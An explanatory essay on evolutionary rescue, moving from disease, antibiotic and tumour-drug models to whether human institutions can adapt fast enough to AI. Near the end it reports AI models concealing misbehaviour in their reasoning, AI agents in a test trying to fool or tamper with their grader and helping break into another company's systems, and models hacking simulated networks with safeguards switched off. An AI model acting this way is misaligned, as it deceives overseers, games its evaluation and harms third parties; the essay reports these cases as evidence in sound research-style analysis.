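Balstad and Baskett's simulations followed individual hosts and allowed the number of infections to change as the hosts adapted. A single gene could reduce a host's chance of infection (resistance), reduce its chance of dying once infected (tolerance) or speed its recovery. Some versions of the disease killed every infected host, while others left survivors, with or without immunity. The disease spread within the population and, in some simulations, also from an outside reservoir, such as another species. In a comparison case, every unadapted host was infected immediately and permanently, so the disease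 acted like a lasting poison.

Each combination was run 2,500 times. A population counted as rescued if it fell below half its normal size and then returned to at least 95 per cent of that size, and if the helpful allele passed a frequency of 45 per cent. With the same allele, rescue was more likely under a spreading disease than under the permanent shock. Larger populations were rescued more often, despite having larger outbreaks.

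Tolerance generally led to rescue more often than resistance, probably because resistant hosts reduce the spread of the disease, which weakens selection for resistance. Tolerant hosts can still catch the disease and pass it on, so selection for tolerance continues.

Populations without an outside reservoir of the disease often recovered without adapting. As their numbers fell, infections became rarer until the disease disappeared by chance, and the hosts grew back with the helpful allele still rare. In such populations, a tolerance allele that greatly reduced fertility could slightly raise the risk of extinction, because it kept the disease circulating and host numbers low. In other runs, the allele spread, the disease disappeared, and the allele became rare again because the hosts no longer needed it.

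These results support treating or sheltering some animals even when conservation managers cannot protect them all. Balstad and Baskett warn against eliminating a disease very quickly if a reservoir could reintroduce it, because the hosts would be no better adapted when it returned. The model's main gap is that the pathogen never evolves. A real pathogen might evolve to overcome the hosts' defences, or to avoid dying out as the hosts become scarce.

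### Tasmanian devils and other hosts

Tasmanian devils, which are meat-eating marsupials, suffer from a contagious cancer that spreads when devils bite each other and pass on living tumour cells. Balstad and Baskett cite local population declines of up to 90 per cent, mostly caused by this disease.

There is good evidence that devils have evolved in response to the disease. In 2016, Brendan Epstein and colleagues reported that the same two regions of the genome showed signs of selection in three separate populations after the disease arrived. Random drift can change small populations, but it is unlikely to change the same regions in all three. Later studies looked for the genetic basis of tumours that shrink without treatment and found that many genes contribute to the devils' response.

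It is less certain that evolution has rescued the devils. They have persisted at sites where the disease has been present for a long time, although models of the epidemic had predicted extinction. But those predictions could have been wrong for reasons other than evolution in the devils, for example if the tumour evolved to spread less easily.

The devils also differ from the simulated hosts, so the model is only a rough guide. Their response involves many genes instead of one. Their cancer has no outside reservoir, so the model would often predict that it disappears as devils become scarce. But devils bite each other when they mate, even when they are scarce, so the disease may persist in small populations.

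The model fits some frogs better. They catch a deadly skin fungus partly from other species that act as reservoirs, and some frog populations are recovering as tolerance alleles spread, even though the fungus is still present. Bell describes an even faster response in Hawaiian crickets, whose males attract a parasitic fly when they sing. A mutation that changes the wings and silences the males spread within 20 generations.

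Other hosts have not adapted in time. Disease has wiped out local populations of bighorn sheep and black-footed ferrets. An introduced fungus destroyed chestnut trees across their range, and the trees apparently did not evolve resistance, which Bell attributes to their long generations.

Balstad and Baskett report that biologists have documented rescue from disease in wild animals more often than rescue from other kinds of stress. Their model offers one explanation, and another is that immune defences sometimes depend on single genes with large effects. But such genes are also easier to detect, and people tend to watch epidemics closely, so part of the difference may arise because biologists are more likely to notice rescue from disease.

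### Resistance as unwanted rescue

A course of antibiotics is a deliberate attempt to drive a bacterial population extinct, and resistance can save it. Bell summarises a review of 24 large studies, which found that patients treated with an antibiotic were more likely to carry bacteria resistant to it. The effect was strongest in the first month, could last for a year, and increased with the number and length of treatments.

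This does not prove that each patient's bacteria were rescued. Some patients may have caught a resistant strain from someone else, and others may have needed more antibiotics because their infections were already resistant. But laboratory populations recover from lethal doses by the same process, and bacterial populations inside a patient are large enough for rescue to happen often.

Vaccines have led to far less resistance than antibiotics. Bell thinks the main reason is population size, because a vaccinated person's immune system attacks an infection while the pathogens are still very rare. Antibiotic treatment usually starts only once the patient has symptoms, when there may be billions of pathogens.

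Farmers have also caused many rescues. Insects had evolved resistance to insecticides in only a few cases by the mid-1940s, but in about 500 species by the mid-1980s. Fungi often evolved resistance to a new class of fungicide within two to seven years of its introduction. In field trials on powdery mildew, a disease of cereals, three treatments raised the frequency of a resistance allele from 2 to 58 per cent, roughly quadrupling the ratio of resistant to susceptible fungi each time.

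Growers responded to resistant mildew by changing fungicides several times between the 1970s and the 1990s. But they made each change after resistance had begun to spread, so they were applying the new fungicide to a large, recovered population with plenty of variation and many new mutations.

Pests evolve resistance to living enemies less often than to chemicals. People have often introduced parasites and predators to control pests, and Bell finds little or no evidence that the pests evolve resistance to them. One possible reason is that a living enemy can evolve in response to a pest's defences.

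### Two drugs at once

Doctors can make rescue much less likely by using several drugs together. If resistance to each drug requires a different mutation, a cell or virus needs all of those mutations at once to survive the combination.

In HIV, for example, combining drugs makes resistance much rarer. Suppose a patient's body makes 10 billion new copies of the virus a day and resistance to each drug requires one particular mutation. At the mutation rate that Alexander and colleagues give, about three in 100,000, some 300,000 copies a day would become resistant to any one drug, and about nine would become resistant to two particular drugs in a single step. Resistance to three drugs would arise in a single step about once in ten years.

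The advantage disappears if the patient takes the drugs one after another and the virus recovers in between. It can then acquire the changes one at a time, like the bacteria that survived a slowly rising dose of rifampicin. Cross-resistance, in which a single mutation protects against several drugs, also removes the advantage. Patients may also be unable to tolerate effective doses of every drug at once.

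### A second drug when the tumour is small

If doctors cannot combine the drugs, they may still be able to choose when to switch. They usually continue with the best available cancer drug until the tumour is gone or starts growing again. In "extinction therapy", they would switch to a second drug while the tumour was still small.

In *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026) simulated this with tumours that grew from a single cell to about a million. In each cycle every cell divided, and 20 per cent of the cells then died even without treatment. In the main simulations, each drug killed 75 per cent of the remaining cells that were sensitive to it, so sensitive cells declined by 60 per cent per cycle while resistant ones increased by 60 per cent. One mutation gave complete resistance to one drug, and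 without treatment resistant cells grew as fast as sensitive ones. Treatment with the first drug stopped when the second began.

The best time to switch to the second drug was usually after seven to nine cycles, when only several hundred sensitive cells would be left. About 400,000 of them remained after one cycle, along with any cells already resistant to the second drug. After too many cycles, cells resistant to the first drug had multiplied, and some of their descendants had acquired resistance to the second.

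The order of the drugs also mattered. The table shows the results for a resistance mutation rate of three in 100,000 per genome per division.

| Sensitive cells killed by first drug | Sensitive cells killed by second drug | Best time to switch | Tumours eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 7 cycles | 81% |
| 75% | 65% | 7 cycles | 81% |
| 65% | 75% | 11 cycles | 61% |

Weakening the second drug hardly changed the chance of eliminating the tumours, but weakening the first lowered it by 20 percentage points. A strong first drug shrinks the tumour quickly and also kills most of the cells that resist only the second drug.

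Whether a tumour died out depended almost entirely on how many of its cells were resistant to the second drug. When treatment switched at the best time, 99 per cent of tumours with no such cells died out. Only 6 per cent died out if these cells made up as much as 0.1 per cent of the tumour, and none did above that level. In some simulated patients it was therefore better to continue the first drug until the last of these cells had gone, slightly after the tumour had reached its smallest size.

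A doctor cannot know that a tumour has reached its smallest size until it starts to grow again. In a further set of simulated patients, switching to a second drug once the tumour had regrown by 10 per cent still eliminated more than 90 per cent of tumours on average. Switching after it had regrown by 150 per cent eliminated about 80 per cent. But a tumour this small may not show up on a scan, so by the time anyone sees it growing, the best time to switch may be long past.

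Without cross-resistance, giving both drugs at once was better than even a well-timed switch, as long as each drug killed at least 45 per cent of sensitive cells. With strong cross-resistance, switching was better. In one comparison, a mutation gave half the full protection against both drugs. Drugs that each killed 40 per cent of sensitive cells eliminated 10 per cent of tumours when given together, while drugs that each killed 80 per cent eliminated 63 per cent when given in sequence.

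Absolute fitness helps explain the reversal. By the model's survival formula, the partly protected cells multiply by about 1.02 per cycle under the combination, just enough to grow, but by 0.96 under a single strong drug. The comparison also favours the sequence because, at the same total dose, it reduces sensitive cells by 68 per cent per cycle, compared with 42 per cent for the combination. The result is therefore a stronger reason to avoid weak combinations that share a resistance mutation than to prefer sequences in general.

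The percentages are unlikely to carry over to patients. A tumour large enough to detect can contain a thousand times as many cells as the simulated ones, so it is much more likely to include cells that resist the second drug. Dabi and colleagues cite separate work in which two strikes were far less effective against very large tumours, and they suggest adding further drugs to the sequence. Their model also leaves out the tumour's spatial structure and any cost of resistance. When resistance built up through many small mutations, there was still a best time to switch, but it was less sharply defined, and fewer tumours died out at high mutation rates.

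### Opponents that strike again and opponents that weaken

The standard formulas assume either one change or steady change, so they overstate the chance of rescue if an opponent watches the population and strikes again when it is smallest. In Orr and Unckless's example, a population of 100,000 has an 18 per cent chance of rescue by new mutation, and an average rescued population falls to about 1,400. If a second, equally severe threat arrives at that point and requires a different new mutation, the chance of surviving it is about 0.3 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if it arrives after the population has grown back to 100,000.

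Repeated threats are dangerous even when nobody plans their timing. In *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment*, Marrec and Bank (2023) modeled a population whose environment alternates between good and harsh conditions. Rescue was less likely when the changes came at irregular intervals than at regular ones.

The same formulas can understate the chance of rescue if the threat weakens as the population declines or adapts. For example, a disease can become rarer as its hosts do, and the new conditions can harm a competitor more than they harm the population.

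An opponent may also evolve to be less deadly. In the 1950s, Australia released the myxoma virus to exterminate its rabbits, and at first the virus killed almost every rabbit it infected. The rabbits evolved resistance, and less deadly strains of the virus spread because a rabbit that lived longer gave insects more time to carry the virus to others. Bell counts the recovery as a rescue through adaptation by both host and pathogen. A calculation based on the original death rate and the rabbits' evolution alone would have underestimated their chance of survival.

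Coevolution does not always favour the host, since a more damaging strain will spread if it infects more new hosts. But a virus that kills its hosts too quickly loses opportunities to spread, which can limit how deadly it becomes. Doctors trying to eliminate a tumour and farmers trying to clear a field of weeds face no such limit.

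## Whether institutional change can count as rescue

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model artificial intelligence (AI) as another evolving rival. They treat people and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth, and briefly link human control of AI to evolutionary rescue.

Human genes will not change fast enough to matter here. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and use as a generation of AI systems. Each cycle takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. If people adapt, it will have to be through their institutions. Institutional adaptation means lasting change in the rules, organisations and practices by which people respond to a threat.

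To count as rescue, institutional change would have to meet the same three criteria as the bacteria in streptomycin: the new conditions caused the decline, inherited adaptation occurred during that decline, and the adaptation caused the recovery.

### What would be declining

The first test requires a shrinking population, and it isn't obvious what that population would be.

| Possible population | Absolute fitness | Decline so far |
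|---|---|---|
| People | Surviving children per person, with 1 meaning exact replacement | None worldwide |
| Organisations that people run | Organisations next year for each one now | In some trades, but not in general |
| Decisions that people control | Decisions they control next year for each one now | Unknown |

The world's population is still growing. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in many countries, but that trend started long before modern AI.

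Lo and Zhao's model shows what an AI-driven decline would require. In it, human growth per generation is

γ + Λ × [f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋]

where γ is growth without AI, f is the share of AI activity that helps people, and β₊ and β₋ are the benefit of helpful activity and the harm from the rest. Λ measures people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI systems become more numerous relative to people.

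Helping people uses an AI system's resources, but selection can still favour some help because systems built on the same software can all fail together, and people may prefer to repair the ones that have helped them. This incentive weakens as AI systems get better at repairing themselves. With the values Lo and Zhao use in their main simulations, people die out in the long run if the systems' ability to restore themselves stays above about one-sixth of people's ability to restore them, because the systems then help too little. The incentive disappears entirely at about one-half. These values are assumptions, so the result does not show how likely such a decline is.

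Companies, schools and charities are easier to treat as a population because they open and close all the time. A new technology can wipe out a whole trade. Public institutions are hard to treat this way, because a country has one parliament and often only one regulator for an industry. Parliaments don't reproduce, so absolute fitness isn't a useful measure for them.

The third possibility, a loss of control over decisions, is closest to what many people fear. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence bit by bit, without a sudden takeover, as AI systems take on their work. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

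This is much like the difference between relative and absolute fitness. Suppose people make 1,000 important decisions a year and AI systems make 100. Later, people make 1,100 and AI systems make 9,900. People's share has fallen from 91 to 10 per cent, although they make more decisions than before. A falling share can still lead to an absolute decline if AI systems use up something that both need. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials.

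It is hard to say whether people's control has started to decline. Kulveit and colleagues reported in January 2025 that labour's share of the US economy had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, and that individual people still guided most economic activity. But pay is a poor measure of control, because a driver who follows an app's every instruction still earns a wage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but only as a conceptual shorthand. The scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest, so two observers could disagree about whether agency is falling. The closest equivalent of extinction would be permanent disempowerment, which the paper distinguishes from low influence at one moment. Permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost every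 realistic way to regain their influence.

### How institutions change

The second test requires the adaptation to be inherited. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to argue that natural selection applies to AI systems: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Organisations meet these conditions loosely. For example, founders carry habits from their old employers into new firms, and some kinds of firm grow faster than others.

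Suppose ten of 100 private hospitals have a doctor check every AI diagnosis, and AI errors begin to ruin the other 90. Most of the 90 might close, and new hospitals modelled on the ten might replace them. The managers of the 90 might instead copy the ten before it is too late, or the government might make checking compulsory. In each case almost every hospital ends up checking, and someone who saw only the start and the end could not tell which of the three had happened.

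Only the first route is natural selection, and it destroys most of the original hospitals. Imitation is a little like bacteria passing genes to their neighbours. Deliberate design is closer to learning or plasticity, because an existing organisation responds to its surroundings. But unlike the extra red blood cells someone gains at high altitude, a law can outlast the people who passed it, and in that sense institutions can inherit what earlier ones learned.

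In Lamarckian inheritance, individuals pass on traits they acquired during their lives. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compared its speed with that of natural selection in a model of AI agents. Natural selection could take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour was rare at first. Inherited learning did not have this problem, because individuals could improve the behaviour they started with. Adaptation was faster still when agents also generated several variants of themselves and kept the best, provided they learned well enough.

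The fastest method had a serious weakness. If the agents judged their variants against the wrong target, more searching led them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance kept improving. Natural selection acts on real outcomes, so it could eventually correct the mistake, but this could be slow.

The same probably applies to institutions, although Lo and Zhao did not model them. For example, a regulator that judges itself by how many inspections it completes could become very efficient at completing inspections without finding problems.

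### Whether organisations adapt or are replaced

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that existing organisations usually can't change easily, which would make selection among organisations matter more. They reasoned that people prefer to deal with organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Doing both takes fixed routines, which are hard to change.

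Hannan and Freeman called this resistance structural inertia and defined it relative to the environment. An organisation is inert if it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change. A ministry that keeps reorganising at the same pace could therefore go from flexible to inert if its surroundings began to change much faster.

Researchers in organisational ecology, the field that grew out of their work, at first assumed that most change came from the founding of new organisations and the failure of old ones. By about 1990 they saw changes within existing organisations as equally important.

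Later evidence suggests that such changes are slow and risky. Patent records show that older firms move into new technical areas more slowly. Among American carmakers between 1885 and 1981, the upheaval of changing core features made firms more likely to fail. A formal version of the theory implies that selection makes each cohort of organisations more inert over time, especially when managers cannot foresee the consequences of a change.

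*A classification of structural inertia* (2018) notes that when conditions shift, inert firms are more likely to fail because they cannot keep pace.

Suppose new conditions give a firm a 10 per cent chance of failing each year. Reorganising would raise this to 20 per cent for three years and then lower it to 4 per cent. After five years, 59 per cent of unchanged firms would still exist, compared with 47 per cent of reorganised ones. The reorganised firms would not have the higher survival rate until the ninth year. If conditions changed again before then, and the reorganised firms had to start over, they would have done better not to reorganise.

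Replacement isn't necessarily quick either. *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary theories of business strategy, points out that founding, failure and internal change all take time. The organisations that exist at any moment may therefore not be the ones current conditions favour, a mismatch biologists would call a lag.

Even fast selection among organisations might not help people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that hand control to AI. The Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two imaginary countries run by AI. One devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends more on resources and technology and becomes more powerful. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will tend to favour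 AI systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

In each of these arguments, competition preserves something other than what people depend on. Removing human managers, for example, could rescue a population of companies.

Lo and Zhao's first model contains a similar problem among people. Telling helpful AI systems from harmful ones takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit. People who skip the effort do better, so the practice dies out. It can last only if those who make the effort keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough other people already do the same.

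These arguments are theoretical and rest on the assumption that nobody changes the rules of the competition. If the law requires every company to keep human oversight, and a court enforces it, oversight no longer puts a company at a disadvantage. Hendrycks lists institutions that encourage cooperation as one possible remedy. Much therefore depends on whether people can design and establish such rules faster than selection acts.

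### The pace of cultural change

Most attempts to measure how fast human culture changes have used objects. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in technologies such as arrowheads, pots and longhouses with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies.

The comparison is difficult because change looks faster when measured over short intervals. Over long intervals, increases and decreases cancel out, and a trait may stay the same for centuries. Perreault therefore estimated the typical change over intervals of the same length.

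| Interval | Animal bodies | Human technologies |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Technologies changed faster, but the difference was small over a single year. They changed only about 19 times as much in a thousand years as in one. It would be a mistake to assume that institutions could sustain the speed of reform in one busy year for a decade.

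Archaeologists cannot easily distinguish a very rapid change from the arrival of a different people, so Perreault's sample may leave out some of the fastest cases. He also did not separate useful changes from changes of fashion. A thicker pot is not necessarily a better one, so the rates he measured are not adaptation rates in the sense used for populations. He also doubted whether the results extend to social norms, institutions or political structures, which are the relevant traits here.

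Other scholars question whether culture has a typical pace. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* describes a dispute between those who see regular patterns in cultural change and those who think chance events and human choices determine it. *Game-Changing Innovations* points to long periods in which tools hardly changed, broken by short bursts of invention, and to sudden losses of skills. An average over such a record is a poor guide to what a society can do in an emergency.

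Perreault's results support the idea that people can adapt faster through culture than through genes, but they don't show that cultural adaptation is fast enough to keep up with AI.

### Can a society change too slowly to survive?

The best argument for calling institutional change rescue is that institutions pass on what they learn and may have to do so before some limit is reached. Arnscheidt and Rothman, whose model linked failed rescue to collapse caused by rapid environmental change, suggest that societies face the same danger. They ask readers to imagine an amount of global warming that would destroy civilisation if it happened over two years but not over 200.

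This thought experiment establishes less than a model or a measurement would. It makes it plausible that at least some threats have a critical speed, but does not show what that speed is or whether the threshold is sharp. Arnscheidt and Rothman acknowledge that researchers disagree about how selection and inheritance work in human societies, and they call for more research on such thresholds.

History offers some support. *Social science perspectives on drivers of and responses to global climate change* describes a comparison of societies that faced sudden climate shifts between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries. Those that adapted well tended to have varied food sources, stores, freedom to move and social networks that reduced risk. Collapse is associated with inflexible or badly timed responses. This pattern fits a race between change and adaptation, although historians who already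 know that a society collapsed may be quicker to call its response inflexible.

The word "collapse" can also mislead. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* argues that breaks in the archaeological record often reflect a society reorganising itself without a collapse in population. The paper also explains why such changes can come late and all at once. Elites defend arrangements that benefit them, people are reluctant to abandon what they have invested in, and few want to disagree with the majority. An old order can therefore last well after it has stopped working, and its end may be part of the adaptation.

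### One world and no controls

If people's control over decisions fell and then recovered after a reform, it would still be very hard to show that the reform caused the recovery, as the third test requires. Ramsayer and colleagues could compare 95 populations of bacteria in one experiment, and Stewart and colleagues could prevent some of their beetles from adapting. But there is only one world economy, and its roughly 200 countries are not independent trials because they copy each other's laws and use many of the same AI systems.

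Lo and Zhao's simulations show why a single history is weak evidence. They ran the same model twice from the same starting point, changing only the timing of the failures that strike all AI systems at once. With five failures in the first human generation, AI spread slowly enough for the human population to keep growing throughout. With only one failure in that generation, the human population eventually declined towards zero. Someone who saw only the first run might have credited human policy for growth that was partly due to luck.

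Studies of smaller communities have similar difficulties. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) review research on sudden changes in societies and the ecosystems they depend on in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*. They find that researchers seldom record cases in which no big change happened. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether a feature that the survivors share helped them survive. They also find that researchers have only a limited ability to observe, measure and compare how adaptable societies are.

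AI also differs from salt or drought because it can respond to attempts to control it. Lo and Zhao calculate that penalties for harmful AI behaviour work only within a certain range. If they are too weak, the behaviour remains worthwhile, and if they are too strong, hiding it is more rewarding than stopping. They cite an experiment in which AI models under strong pressure not to reveal misbehaviour in their written reasoning kept misbehaving and concealed it. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

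Viruses and tumours also evolve in response to treatment, so this alone does not rule out the comparison with rescue. The larger difference is that people build AI systems and can decide how quickly to improve them, whereas yeast cannot control how fast the salt concentration rises.

AI systems may also continue to need people. In a version of Lo and Zhao's model in which the systems cannot repair themselves at all, the human population never dies out, because fewer people make fewer repairs, which eventually leaves fewer AI systems. The hosts of a disease can survive for the same reason if the disease disappears as they become scarce. But this protection ends if the systems learn to maintain themselves.

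### Acting before the decline

People can see a threat coming and change the rules before any decline begins, whereas natural selection prepares a population for new conditions only by luck.

*Position* (2026) proposes doing this with a "token tax" on the use of AI (tokens are the small pieces of text that AI systems process). It argues that governments look after their citizens partly because they depend on their citizens' work and taxes. If most revenue came from AI, this incentive would weaken, so governments should pass the tax while they still have a reason to. The paper compares this future to oil-dependent countries and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose example suggests that a government can live off oil and still spend heavily on its citizens. The argument about timing is stronger,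 because a law is easier to pass while the people it protects still have influence.

If an early measure like this worked, there might be no decline to observe. It could still count as rescue in principle, since Uecker and colleagues include even a barely visible dip if the population would otherwise have died out. In practice, it would be almost impossible to tell whether the measure had prevented extinction or the threat had been a false alarm. "Prevention" seems a better word for successful early action.

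Foresight can also make things worse, because people, unlike beetles, can bring on a decline by expecting it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over. Fewer people then learn it, which makes the switch to machines more likely and more necessary.

### What carries over from biology

Humans would undergo evolutionary rescue in the literal sense only if their population fell and genetic change brought it back, a process far too slow to be a response to AI. The term applies almost literally to companies that are dying out under competition from AI, if their numbers recover because new companies inherit the survivors' routines, though strict biologists might object that routines are not genes. The term is an analogy when people redesign their laws to keep control over decisions.

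Rescue formulas that depend on counting individuals do not apply to institutions. A legal system has no sensible starting population or mutation rate, so nobody can calculate its chance of rescue.

The theory of a moving optimum is more useful, because it requires only a gap between the rules and the conditions they are meant for, a rate at which people close that gap, and a limit on the gap they can tolerate. In any system that closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year, steady change leads to a steady gap, while change that keeps accelerating eventually pushes the gap past the limit. Slowing the acceleration then usually delays that point more than speeding up adaptation by the same factor.

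Real institutions may not close the gap so smoothly. Some do nothing for years and then change a great deal after a crisis. For those, the average speed of reform matters less than whether people can recover from the crisis that prompts it.

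## How fast institutions adapt compared with AI systems

Applying the theory of a moving optimum requires estimates of how fast the threat and the response change. Testers publish several figures for how fast AI systems improve. For institutions, the evidence is mostly dates, such as when a government proposed a law and when officials could first enforce it.

### How fast AI systems improve

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, not the time the model takes. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks, then has each model attempt the same work.

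An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of every two-hour job.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days across models released since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. Both figures are approximate, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March. The trend seems robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either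 direction.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

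Hacking gives a more concrete measure, because a model either takes over a network or it doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to succeed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

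AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, typically in about 15 hours and for $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for much longer.

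The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results show what the models can do to an undefended network, which is more than a member of the public could do with the models.

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models have since exceeded the second estimate too.

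### How long laws and security upgrades take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. On 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal, the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

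The starting point is debatable. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, in which ChatGPT became a central concern after its release in November 2022. The response took 44 months if counted from that release.

Security upgrades can be slower still. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in common use. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first "post-quantum" cryptography standards in August 2024. Most organisations still have to adopt them.

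On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards, scheduling it for the first half of 2027, less than seven months away. They could plan to move this quickly because the standards already existed. If the weaknesses had been in the new standards, the companies would have had nothing to switch to. Standing variation gives a declining population the same advantage as having the standards ready.

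| What happened | Time taken | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| The length of software tasks that models complete half the time doubled | 131 days | Progress on self-contained tasks with clear answers |
| Models went from beating a weakly defended network to beating Zero Energy | About 7 months | Attacking skill without safeguards or defenders |
| AISI designed, built and secured Zero Energy | 5 months | How fast one institute can build a harder test |
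| The EU AI Act went from proposal to enforcement powers | 63 months | How fast a law passes and takes effect, not how well it works |
| Anthropic and OpenAI switch to post-quantum cryptography | Under 7 months (planned) | How fast two companies can install existing standards |

### Why the speeds have no common unit

A biologist can measure a population's heat tolerance and the surrounding temperature in the same unit, degrees. The biologist can therefore say that selection closes 2.5 per cent of the gap each generation, and compare this with the speed of warming. There is no common scale for the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete and the strength of a law. The AI Act presumably closed part of the gap between Europe's rules and the systems they cover, but nobody can say what percentage.

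Dividing one speed by the other would produce a number with no clear meaning. A quantity that doubles every 196 days grows about 900-fold in the 63 months that the AI Act took. If lawmakers had worked twice as fast, it would have grown about 30-fold, so the first figure doesn't mean that the law was 900 times too slow.

The scale for AI is uncertain too. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI ability with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. A higher score usually means a better model, but doesn't show how much better. For example, the statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than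 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The theory of a moving optimum gives opposite forecasts from the same data, depending on the scale used. Measured in doublings, a horizon that doubles every 131 days advances at a constant speed, so a response that closes a fixed share of the gap would settle at a constant lag. Measured in hours, the same horizon accelerates exponentially, and any fixed response eventually falls too far behind. Choosing between the forecasts would require knowing how much harm each further doubling makes possible, which METR's tests don't measure.

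Speed in real work may also differ from speed on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability for September 2026, while the companies' records implied roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These gaps are ratios of 133 and 177, but they fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares matching models, so about a factor of four seems to come from comparing the best model on the chart with weaker ones in use.

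That is still a large discrepancy, and METR's own caveats are consistent with it. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic grading, and METR reports that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. But an 80 per cent horizon is a harsh measure for messy work, because even a perfect model will fall short of 80 per cent if a quarter of the requests in an office are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implies, although four months is a short record.

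For these reasons, a rescue ratio can't be calculated yet. Lo and Zhao's coevolution model includes growth rates for people and for AI systems, but they are assumed rather than measured.

### Which quantities would matter

To apply the earlier result for accelerating change, someone would have to measure how quickly the threat accelerates, how fast institutions close the gap, whether their response also accelerates, and how large a gap people can tolerate.

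In the next table, the threat's speed doubles every 4.3 months, matching METR's doubling time of 131 days. The other values are invented. The gap starts at zero and at first widens by one unit a month, institutions close it at a rate of 5 per cent a month, and people can tolerate a gap of up to 50 units.

| Change to the example | Months until the gap exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
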